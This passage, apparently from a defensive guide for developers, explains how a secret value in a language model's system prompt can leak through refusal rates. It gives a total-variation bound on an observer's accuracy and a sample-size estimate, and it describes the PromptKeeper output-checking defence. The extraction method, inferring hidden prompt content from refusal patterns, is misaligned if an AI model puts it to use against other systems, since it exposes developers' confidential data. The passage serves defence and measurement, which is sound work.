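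The balance is worse for a confidential value in the prompt, especially one with only two possibilities, because a refusal can then reveal almost as much as an answer. Keeping the value out of the prompt is a better option here than safety training. If the model needs the value, the developer can check the replies for leaks. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes a defence called PromptKeeper, which uses a statistical test to detect replies that reveal the system prompt and regenerates them with a dummy prompt instead.

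A developer can measure the signal directly by sending the same requests with different invented values in the prompt and comparing the replies. If two values are equally likely and the observer sees only whether the model refused, the best accuracy anyone can achieve from one reply is

½ × (1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation between the two distributions of replies. Refusal rates of 80% and 10% differ by 0.7, so the observer could be right 85% of the time. Rates of 12% and 10% would allow only 51%. Small differences accumulate over many replies, though, so the developer should test as many as the product lets one person collect. Detecting a gap of two points is also expensive. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 3,800 replies for each value.
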